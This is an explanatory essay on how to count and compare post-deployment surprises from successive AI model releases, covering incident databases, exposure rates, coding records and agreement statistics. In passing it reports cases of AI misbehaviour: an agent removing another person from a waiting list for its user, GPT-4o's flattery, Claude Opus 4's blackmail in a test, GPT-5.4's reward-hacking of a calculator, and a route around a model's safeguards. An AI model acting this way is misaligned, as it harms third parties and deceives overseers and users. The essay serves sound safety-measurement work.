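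If a source gives only a product's name, such as "ChatGPT", the researcher can look up which version was running on the day of the event. This doesn't work during a gradual rollout or an A/B test, when two people using the same product can get answers from different models. In those cases, leaving the version blank is safer than assuming it was the newest one.

An event that lasts for months may involve several versions. If an update introduces a fault and the next two updates keep it, the fault should count once, against the update that introduced it. Failing to fix it in the later updates may deserve criticism, but by then the fault is no longer a surprise.

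The cause of a surprise may also lie outside the model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) separate the effects of training from those of the system prompt and of *scaffolding*, the code that connects a model to its users and tools. They also consider problems in the agent's surroundings, such as a faulty tool or a misleading web page. One of their examples is from May 2025, when Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that told Grok how to respond on a political topic.

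Ezell and colleagues note that a developer's system prompt may be absent when other companies connect to the model directly. So if a behaviour appears in the developer's app but not over a direct connection, the prompt or the scaffolding is a likely cause. The event is then attributed to the dated change in the app, not to the model's original release.

One fault can also affect several developers. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfigured test environment managed by Irregular. If that is right, each developer's total should rise by one, because each was surprised. The industry's total number of faults should also rise by only one, although adding up the developers' totals would give three.

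### How long to keep counting

Suppose an older model has been available for 24 months and has produced 12 surprises, while a newer one has produced 4 in 6 months. The total has fallen by two-thirds. The monthly rates are

12 / 24 = 0.50 and 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67,

so the rate has risen by a third. Neither figure is strong evidence of a change. If both models had the same underlying rate and the surprises were independent, the newer one would have at least 4 of the 16 about 40% of the time.

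Rates can also mislead because surprises may not be spread evenly over a model's life. Users probably find many of them in the first few weeks, when many people are trying the new model. If 9 of the older model's 12 surprises came in its first six months, the fair comparison is 9 against 4, and the newer model looks better. If only 2 did, the comparison is 2 against 4, and the newer model looks worse. The older model's monthly rate is the same in both cases.

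Researchers comparing two models should use equal windows, such as the first six months after each release, and apply the same deadline for reports to both.

Observing models for equal periods doesn't equalize how much they are used, so counts for a model with ten times as many users still need to be adjusted for exposure. Equal windows also work badly for short-lived releases. OpenAI replaced the October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT after 22 days, so a six-month count for that version would include more than five months in which hardly anyone could use it. A 14-day window would suit such updates better but would miss most problems that emerge slowly.

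The starting date also affects how much public use the window covers. If staff use a model for four months before its release, a six-month window that begins with internal use includes only two months of public use. A competitor that releases its model immediately would have six months of public use in a window of the same length, and would probably record more surprises for that reason alone.

Any fixed window leaves out surprises that happen after it closes. A model may fail only at the end of a tax year, or gain a reputation for good advice that leads people to stop checking its answers. Researchers should keep recording these late events, but publish them separately so that they don't make older models look worse.

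## How the choice of definition changes the trend

Nobody publishes a count of post-deployment surprises. The closest data are counts of AI incidents, which are rising. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that the total in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Until 2022 the yearly total had stayed below 100. In the OECD's monitor (AIM), monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, and the six-month average was 326.

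The AIID's 362 incidents average about 30 a month, so the AIM's monthly average is roughly eleven times as high. Stanford HAI notes that both series increase sharply, which is some evidence that the upward trend is real, but the difference between them is too large for both to measure the same thing.

### Why the AIM finds eleven times as many

Much of the gap comes from how the two databases find cases. The AIM's software searches the news in many languages every day, while the AIID's editors check submissions by hand. Stanford HAI says checking by hand gives better records but slows additions. The AIM also splits some events into several entries, as it did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

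Hazards probably don't explain the gap, because the search that Stanford HAI links to selects only incidents. But they make it hard to say how large the AIM is. The OECD's two figures for daily entries, about 10 and about 30, would mean roughly 300 or 900 incidents and hazards a month. On the AIM's main page, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), 8 of 16 entries dated 1 to 16 September 2026 were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could halve the price of Bitcoin. If half of all entries were hazards, 326 incidents a month would imply about 21 entries a day, which matches neither of the OECD's figures.

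The same entries can easily show opposite trends, depending on the measure. According to the same page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". That share is a poor measure of safety because AI news includes product launches and stock prices. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI investment, the share of incidents would fall without any model becoming safer.

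### Totals for past years keep changing

The AIID's editors have been adding records faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new record numbers for August to October 2025. The February 2026 edition has 108, the May edition 109 and the August edition 148. In September the AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured Incident 1697, 79 numbers after the last in the August edition.

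These numbers are based on when editors created the records, which can be long after the events. Of the first 122 records in the August edition, only 41 have dates in the three months the edition covers, and one is dated 2020. Atherton warns that clusters in the batch partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search local news for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo. For the May edition, he had searched Balkan news sources and fact-checking services for incidents the database had missed.

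The total for 2025 is therefore still growing. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gave an early count of 346, and by April 2026 the AI Index had 362. At least 37 records in the August edition are dated 2025, and at least four are dated 2024. If nothing else had changed, these additions would bring the 2025 total to 399 and raise the increase from 2024 to 2025 from 55% to 68%. Comparisons between a recent year and an older one are uneven because editors have had much less time to search for the recent year's incidents.

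Our World in Data has changed how it describes the AIID's figures. The 2025 edition of *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* presented them as cases of "ethical misuse of AI", while the 2026 edition describes them as cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist fits the newer description much better than the older one.

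### Missing incidents and a missing denominator

Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects increased media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the AIID. Atherton and McGregor add that the database may under-represent harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration. They caution that a lack of records for a sector or country is not evidence that it has no incidents.

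This bias can distort comparisons between model generations. If companies move from public chatbots to agents that work on internal files, more of the failures will be hidden from journalists. The AIID's total could then fall even as the models cause more problems.

The AIID also counts incidents without measuring how much AI is used. If use of AI grew by more than 55% between 2024 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell even on the original figures. But there is no obvious unit of use for a total that mixes robotaxis, facial recognition and voice cloning. Miles driven, for example, would apply only to robotaxis.

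### Counting behaviour instead of harm

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for AI behaviour that departs from users' instructions. This is closer to a count of surprises, because an event can count without harming anyone. According to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, the Observatory collects reports from users of the social network X and looks for clear signs of deception or manipulation. In one case, a man's personal agent removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. Most reports come from programmers, and most of the events did no serious harm.

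The Observatory recorded 306 events in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If the 2026 total of 1,664 covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 events a month, so June was unusually low and July was only about 28% above that average. Publicity may also have contributed to the rise, because OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and users who had read about it may have been quicker to post about their own agents.

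A count from inside the developers would be much larger. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Depending on the source, counts of AI incidents range from a few hundred a year, to a few hundred a month, to tens of thousands.

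### Why none of these is a count of surprises per release

To calculate surprises per release, a researcher has to know which release was responsible for each one, and the databases often don't include that information. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. In Voice&Data's count for 2025, ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 346 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, but most incidents weren't linked to a particular system. The 35 ChatGPT incidents would still have to be divided among all the models that ran in ChatGPT that year.

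The number of releases also changes. If developers release twice as many models in a year and the average release causes as many incidents as before, the yearly incident total doubles.

Many of the incidents are also poor evidence about testing. Of the 346 incidents, 179 involved synthetic voices, videos or images that impersonated someone. Booth describes an eightfold increase since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Better testing should catch such failures, so the finding is mildly encouraging. But the number of these failures can still rise while their share of a growing total falls, and the share would fall if scams multiplied and nothing else changed.

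### An invented register with six trends

The following example uses made-up numbers to show how each rule treats a known set of events. Suppose a developer releases three generations of a model, A, B and C. Researchers observe each generation for the same number of months and record everything unexpected, harmful or embarrassing that comes to light.

| Counting rule | A | B | C | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
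| All events | 10 | 16 | 24 | Rises |
| Acknowledged by the developer | 3 | 8 | 16 | Rises steeply |
| Corrected | 2 | 5 | 4 | Rises, then dips |
| Severe | 4 | 4 | 5 | Almost flat |
| Not known or forecast before release | 8 | 6 | 4 | Falls |
| Severe and not known | 3 | 2 | 2 | Falls, then flat |
| Exposure (million user-months) | 100 | 400 | 1,200 | Rises twelvefold |

A critic could truthfully say that acknowledged failures have increased more than fivefold, and the developer could reply that unforeseen events have halved. A regulator who counts only severe events would see little change. Corrections doubled from A to C but fell from B to C, so their trend depends on the starting point.

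Some of these changes are too small to be good evidence of a trend. By the coin-toss test used earlier for severe events, even a fall from 8 to 4 could easily happen by chance if use had stayed the same.

None of the rules directly shows the trend in events that the developer had known about or forecast. Subtracting the unforeseen events from all events in the table shows that these rose from 2 to 10 to 20 over the three generations. The developer seems to have become much better at predicting trouble but not much better at preventing it. If "less surprising" means that the developer's forecasts have improved, generation C is the best of the three, though users who never read system cards may well feel that it is the worst.

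The fall from 8 to 4 doesn't prove that testing improved either. The developer may have learned about the behaviours from complaints about A and B, then listed them in the documents for C. That would help users, but it would come from having two earlier generations to learn from.

### Dividing by exposure

People used generation C twelve times as much as generation A, so C had far more opportunities to go wrong. The next table gives events per 100 million user-months.

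| Counting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Acknowledged | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Corrected | 2 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Severe | 4 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Not known or forecast | 8 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Severe and not known | 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Now every line falls. The rate for all events drops by 80%, although the raw number more than doubled.

Dividing by user-months is right when each use carries its own risk of harm, as with the dangerous medical doses discussed earlier. Generation A had 4 severe events in 100 million user-months. At the same rate, generation C would have had about 48, but it had 5. If these were separate accidents to separate people, the average user of C was much safer, which the raw counts alone would not show.

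Dividing can mislead when the unit is a fault. Once a user has found a fault, the next thousand users who run into it add nothing to the count. Suppose three generations are identical, each with 20 hidden faults, and users discover any given fault at an average rate of once per 100 million user-months. After *E* million user-months, the expected number of discovered faults is

*F* = 20 × (1 − e^(−*E*/100)).

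| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million user-months) | 100 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Faults discovered | 12.6 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Faults per 100 million user-months | 12.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The models are equally faulty, but the raw count rises by more than half and the rate falls by 87%. This fall looks very similar to the register's, from 10 to 4 to 2. If the events in the register are distinct faults, the falling rate is not evidence that the models improved.

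A low rate is also little reassurance when a fault only has to be discovered once. Suppose one user of generation C finds a sentence that switches off the model's safeguards and posts it online. Over 1,200 million user-months, this discovery adds only about 0.08 to the rate per 100 million user-months. But anyone can now copy the sentence, and the hundreds of millions of harmless conversations don't reduce the damage.

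It is better to compare faults after the same amount of use. If researchers count only the faults found in each generation's first 100 million user-months, the three identical models all have an expected count of 12.6. However, generation C may reach that limit within a few weeks, too early for slow problems such as emotional dependence to appear. Early users may also be more adventurous than later ones.

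User-months are also a crude measure of exposure, because someone who asks a chatbot three questions and someone whose agent edits files all day each contribute one. If people give generation C longer tasks, its exposure has grown more than twelvefold, and counting tasks or actions would be fairer.

### What goes into a recorded count

All of these counts can be written as a product:

recorded count = real events × chance of detection × chance of meeting the rule,

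or *R* = *N* × *d* × *m*. Here *N* is the number of events that really happened, *d* is the chance that one of them comes to the researchers' attention, and *m* is the chance that a detected event meets the criterion. With chances, the formula gives the expected count. It is exact if *d* and *m* are the proportions that were actually detected and accepted.

The invented register holds only detected events, so its top line is *N* × *d*. Suppose users and researchers detected 25% of the real events for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. The real numbers would be

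10 / 0.25 = 40, 16 / 0.40 = 40 and 24 / 0.60 = 40.

The whole increase would then come from better detection. Acknowledged events rise faster than all events because *m* also rises, from 30% to 50% to 67%.

Applying the same detection rates to the unforeseen events gives about 32, 15 and 7, a steeper fall than the register shows. These estimates assume that people notice unforeseen events as readily as familiar ones. They may not, because a problem nobody has described is hard to search for.

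Small increases in each factor also compound. If real incidents rose by 20%, detection by 15% and the chance of meeting the rule by 12.5%, the recorded count would rise by 55%, the same as the AIID's increase from 2024 to 2025. Nobody knows whether the AIID's increase had this mix of causes, but we can't rule it out from the total alone.

The criteria are sensitive to different factors:

| Criterion | Most sensitive to | What can move the count if the models stay the same |
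|---|---|---|
| None (all events) | Detection | More reporters, more editors, searches in more languages |
| Acknowledgement | Meeting the rule | The developer becomes more or less open |
| Correction | Meeting the rule | Repairs get cheaper, or the developer stops announcing them |
| Severity | Real events | More use, or plain luck |
| Novelty | Meeting the rule | The developer publishes more specific warnings, or the researcher accepts vaguer ones |

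Severity is the exception because severe events are harder to miss, so *d* can change less, although *N* still grows with use.

If researchers took a sample of the same size from every model, like the one Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4, and searched each sample in the same way, a rise in use or press coverage would no longer inflate the count.

### The real cases under each rule

The next table applies the criteria to twelve of the cases described earlier. "Admitted miss" means the developer said its tests or checks failed to catch the behaviour. "Severe" uses the list of harms in the EU's AI Act. The table includes the Hugging Face intrusion, although a public-release rule would exclude most of it.

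| Case | Confirmed | Admitted miss | Corrected | Severe | Not known or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test, May 2025 | Yes, at release | No | No | No | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
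| Grok 4's surname, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Claude's serving bugs, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 | By implication | No | Yes | Depends on grouping | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, March 2026 | Yes | For the rate | Unclear | No | Kind known, rate wrong |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, March 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
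| Claude Code's memory bug, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Way around Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kind expected, technique new |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

Only three cases clearly meet every criterion except severity: GPT-4o's sycophancy, Claude's serving bugs and Claude Code's memory bug. No case clearly meets the severity criterion. If a count requires severity, the table might contain no surprises.

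xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on old instructions that it had restored by accident, which suggests that it hadn't foreseen the posts. But Stanford HAI describes an update that relaxed safety filters, and reports critics' view that this decision made the harm predictable. Whether the posts count as unforeseen therefore depends on which account of the update is right. After Grok produced sexualised images, Booth reports, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing. These measures are clearly a correction, but they confirm the behaviour only indirectly.

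The table has one clear correction in 2024, five in 2025 and three in 2026. These counts don't show that releases got worse and then improved, because the cases were chosen to illustrate difficulties with the rules. An ordinary release that caused no trouble had no chance of being included, and neither did a surprise that nobody documented.

The selection also favours some criteria over others. The developer commented publicly in all twelve cases, because without a developer's account there was too little information to fill in a row. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers respond, whereas the AIID has responses for only a small minority of its incidents. Anthropic accounts for five of the twelve rows, largely because it publishes long explanations of what went wrong.

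## Recording events so that several definitions can be compared

A researcher who records only whether each event was a surprise has to review every event again whenever someone proposes a different definition. A better approach is to record the facts that the definitions depend on, such as what the developer said and what it had warned about, and apply the definitions afterwards. The researcher can then use the same records to count acknowledged events, severe events, or events that were both.

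### The record

The table shows one possible record, filled in for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

| Field | What the coder enters | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model and the dated update | GPT-4o, update of 24–25 April |
| Event date | When the behaviour first occurred in use | From 24 April |
| Discovery date | When the developer noticed it, or an outsider if that was earlier | 27 April at the latest |
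| Behaviour | A description without any judgement of how surprising it was | Flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions |
| Setting | The product, the tools and the kind of task | Conversations in ChatGPT |
| Acknowledgement | The strength of each statement, with its date | Disavowal in the first post, admission on 2 May |
| Corrective action and stated cause | What changed, when, and the developer's explanation | Prompt edit, then a rollback from 28 April; training changes had together weakened the main reward signal |
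| Severity | The kind of harm and its level | Unknown |
| Matching passage | The words in the release documents that come closest to predicting the behaviour | None found; the Model Spec discourages sycophancy but doesn't predict it |
| Exposure | Conversations or user-months during the observation window | Unknown |

Whether an event counts as a surprise depends on the definition, so the record has no "surprise" field. A definition that requires an admission is checked against the acknowledgement field, and one that requires novelty is checked against the matching passage.

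The record needs "unknown" as a separate value. A coder enters "none found" if she searches the saved system card and finds no warning, and "unknown" if nobody saved the card. If she left the field blank in either case, someone adding up the records later would probably read it as "no". Some answers fall between known and unknown. One of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes, described by Sidhu and colleagues, lets annotators mark a cause of failure as either "known" or "potential".

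Coders should add new information without deleting the old entry, because a later admission doesn't change what the public knew in the first week. Each record should also have an identifier for the underlying fault, so that researchers can count either faults or individual events from the same data.

### What existing templates record

Several organisations have designed forms for reporting AI incidents. None of the four compared here has a field for what anyone expected before release.

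The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and reduces them to 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four resources, and the other 19 fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, the supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's version are optional, so a report can meet the framework's requirements without the information needed to compare releases.

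*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for CSET, proposes a list of components for mandatory reporting. The list comes closest to recording expectations because it includes the system card, the model card and the safeguards in place. An investigator would therefore have the right documents, but no component requires her to compare them with the event.

The European Commission's template is for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal lists the template's nine items in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. One is a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguard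 failures. Another is any related pattern the company detected while monitoring the model, such as a series of near misses. This item could show that the company had a warning after release, but not what it had predicted before release.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents AIR, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, compiled from 602 candidates after merging duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The registry excludes deepfakes and most text-only jailbreaks, so it covers only some of the events that a count of surprises would need to include.

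| Field | OECD framework | CSET components | Commission template | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Optional | Through the system or model card | Model involved | System and vendor |
| Event date | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end | Start and end | Date of disclosure |
| Discovery date | No | No | No | No |
| Setting | Task, industry, autonomy | Purpose, sector, location | Inputs and chain of events | Type of system, autonomy |
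| Strength of acknowledgement | No | No | No | No |
| Corrective action | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | Five levels | Seven factors | Resulting harm | Whether real harm occurred |
| Expected before release | No | No | No | No |
| Exposure | Breadth of deployment | Size of exposed population | No | No |

The four forms have no question about whether the developer foresaw the event. This is understandable, since they are meant to help people understand and prevent harm, and an injured person needs help whether or not the developer foresaw the injury. But even full compliance with all four would not produce a count of unforeseen events. Adding one question would be enough to make that count possible: "Which passage in the documents published at release, if any, described this behaviour?"

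The proposed record should borrow AIR's field for how an event became public. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or vulnerabilities reported to vendors. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm will fall, even if agents do just as much damage.

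### Coding without knowing the answer

The researcher should publish dated counting rules before anyone looks at the totals. She will find gaps in the rules as soon as she tries them, so she should test them first on events that won't enter the count, perhaps from a developer outside the study. If another gap appears later, she can amend the rules, recode every event, and publish the results under both versions.

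She also has to freeze the known-issue baseline at release, before the company revises its documents. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a similar reason for starting early: information about what led to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. Companies that sign the Code also agree to keep a dated changelog for their safety frameworks. A similar changelog for system cards would make it much easier to tell which warnings came first.

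If possible, coders should not know which model generation an event belongs to. A coder who believes that new models are safer may read an ambiguous warning generously when it comes from a new system card. An assistant can remove model names and replace calendar dates with the number of days since release. They can also copy the closest passages from the system card, so that the coder can compare the behaviour with the warning without opening the card.

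Hiding the model generation from coders won't always work. An event in which an agent spends six hours editing files is obviously not from 2023. The researcher can check the blinding by asking the coders to guess the generation of each event after they have finished. With three equally common generations, they should be right about a third of the time if the blinding worked. If they are right 80% of the time, it has failed, and the researcher should report that.

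Two people should code every event without seeing each other's answers. In AIR, a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. Such a check can find mistakes but can't measure how often two people would independently reach the same answer, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

### Why 86% agreement is weaker than it sounds

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 events was new. Each marks 20 as new, and they give the same answer for 86.

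| | Second coder: new | Second coder: not new |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: new** | 13 | 7 |
| **First coder: not new** | 7 | 73 |

Much of this agreement would have occurred if they had marked 20 events each at random. Both would have chosen "new" for about 4% of events and "not new" for about 64%, so the expected agreement is

*p*ₑ = 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement,

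κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56.

As with the MIT tracker's severity ratings, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.56 is a fairer measure of the coders' agreement than the 86%, because they agreed mostly on events that neither considered new. Of the 27 events that at least one coder marked as new, both marked only 13.

Even though both coders count 20 events, their disagreement can reverse the trend between model generations. Suppose 7 of the 13 agreed events come from an older generation and 6 from a newer one. If the first coder's other 7 events all come from the older generation and the second coder's all come from the newer one, the first coder will report that surprises fell from 14 to 6, and the second that they rose from 7 to 13.

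Kappa drops when one answer is rare, even if the coders agree on most events. If two coders each mark 5 of 100 events as new and agree on 96 of the 100, kappa is only about 0.58. Researchers should therefore publish the full two-by-two table for each field, and a separate one for each generation if there are enough events. They should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, and keep the original answers after the coders resolve those disagreements.

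### Publishing every reasonable rule

Once the records are complete, a computer can apply dozens of rules in a few seconds. The researcher should report the results in one table, with a row for each rule she listed in advance and a column for each generation, as in the invented register. She should also name the rule that best fits her main question. For a study of testing, that rule might be to count faults whose behaviour was missing from the baseline, over the same amount of use for each generation.

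She must not choose the main rule after seeing the trends. Suppose nothing has changed between two generations, so that each rule is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. If she tries six independent rules, the probability that at least one shows a fall is

1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.98.

Requiring statistical significance only partly prevents a researcher from picking a rule for its result. If each of the six rules has a 5% chance of producing a significant fall by luck, at least one will do so about 26% of the time. Real rules share many of the same events, so the real figure is lower, but the problem remains. A rule's p-value is valid only if the researcher would have reported that rule whatever it showed, and a reader who sees only the reported rule cannot tell how many others she tried.

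A good idea that arrives late isn't wasted, since she can label it as an afterthought and test it on the next release.

A trend is not necessarily well supported just because most rules in the table show it. If eight of ten rules show a fall in surprises, all eight results may depend on the same four events. The rules that give a different result are often more informative, because they show which assumption the trend depends on.

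### Putting limits on the unknowns

The simplest way to handle unknown values is to calculate the count twice, first treating every unknown as a "no" and then as a "yes". In the example below, each generation has 30 events, and the question is whether each event was new.

| | New | Not new | Unknown | Possible count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 14 | 10 | 6 | 14 to 20 |
| Newer generation | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 to 18 |

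Ignoring the unknowns would give a fall from 14 to 8. The true change could be anything from a fall of 12 to a rise of 4, so the records don't establish its direction. If further research showed that 6 of the newer generation's unknowns were not new and left 4 unresolved, its count would be between 8 and 12. The older generation's count is at least 14, so a fall would then be certain for these 60 events.

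Kumar and colleagues apply the same method to a different question in AIR. They classified 380 records as cases in which an agent acted, and 33% of those involved real harm. It was debatable who or what had acted in 113 of the registry's records. Depending on how these are classified, the share involving real harm could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

Such limits account for doubts about the recorded events, but not for events nobody recorded. One partial check is to remove a source and see how much the result changes. Among the 336 AIR records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm. Without the largest source, a single website, the share was 31%, and without the ten largest it was 40%. If a trend disappears when one prolific blogger is left out, it probably reflects what that blogger chose to write about.

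### The cost, and the data that developers hold

Recording events this way would take a lot of work. If two coders each spent an hour on every record in a registry the size of AIR, they would need 974 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Comparing events with long system cards could take even longer. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A new record that takes this much work to fill in could end up just as incomplete.

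The researchers could keep the work manageable by studying three model generations from two developers and having the second coder check a random sample of the events instead of all of them. They could still estimate kappa from the sample, but less precisely.

The objection that developers hold the most useful data is harder to answer. Outsiders usually can't fill in the exposure field, and they learn the discovery date only if the company publishes it. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases also tend to lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They recommend that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. CSET recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that aren't apparent when a company first reports an incident.

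Companies may cooperate less if they expect their answers to be used against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. The EU's Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company might still hesitate to tell a regulator that its tests missed a problem.

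A register built from public sources could still fill in much of the record for well-documented events. The behaviour, the public acknowledgement, any announced correction and any published system card are available to anyone. Using several kinds of source helps. The same paper describes a study of aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7% that had come from elsewhere. A public register could similarly combine users' posts, researchers' disclosures and news reports, then send each record to the developer to complete the empty fields. If the developer didn't reply, those fields would stay "unknown".

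Such a register could show whether the four criteria produce different trends for the same public events, and which developers publish warnings specific enough to check. It could not estimate how often a model surprises its users, because silent patches and unnoticed failures would be missing and exposure would mostly be unknown. Kumar and colleagues likewise state that AIR's counts do not measure how common failures are or which vendor is riskier.
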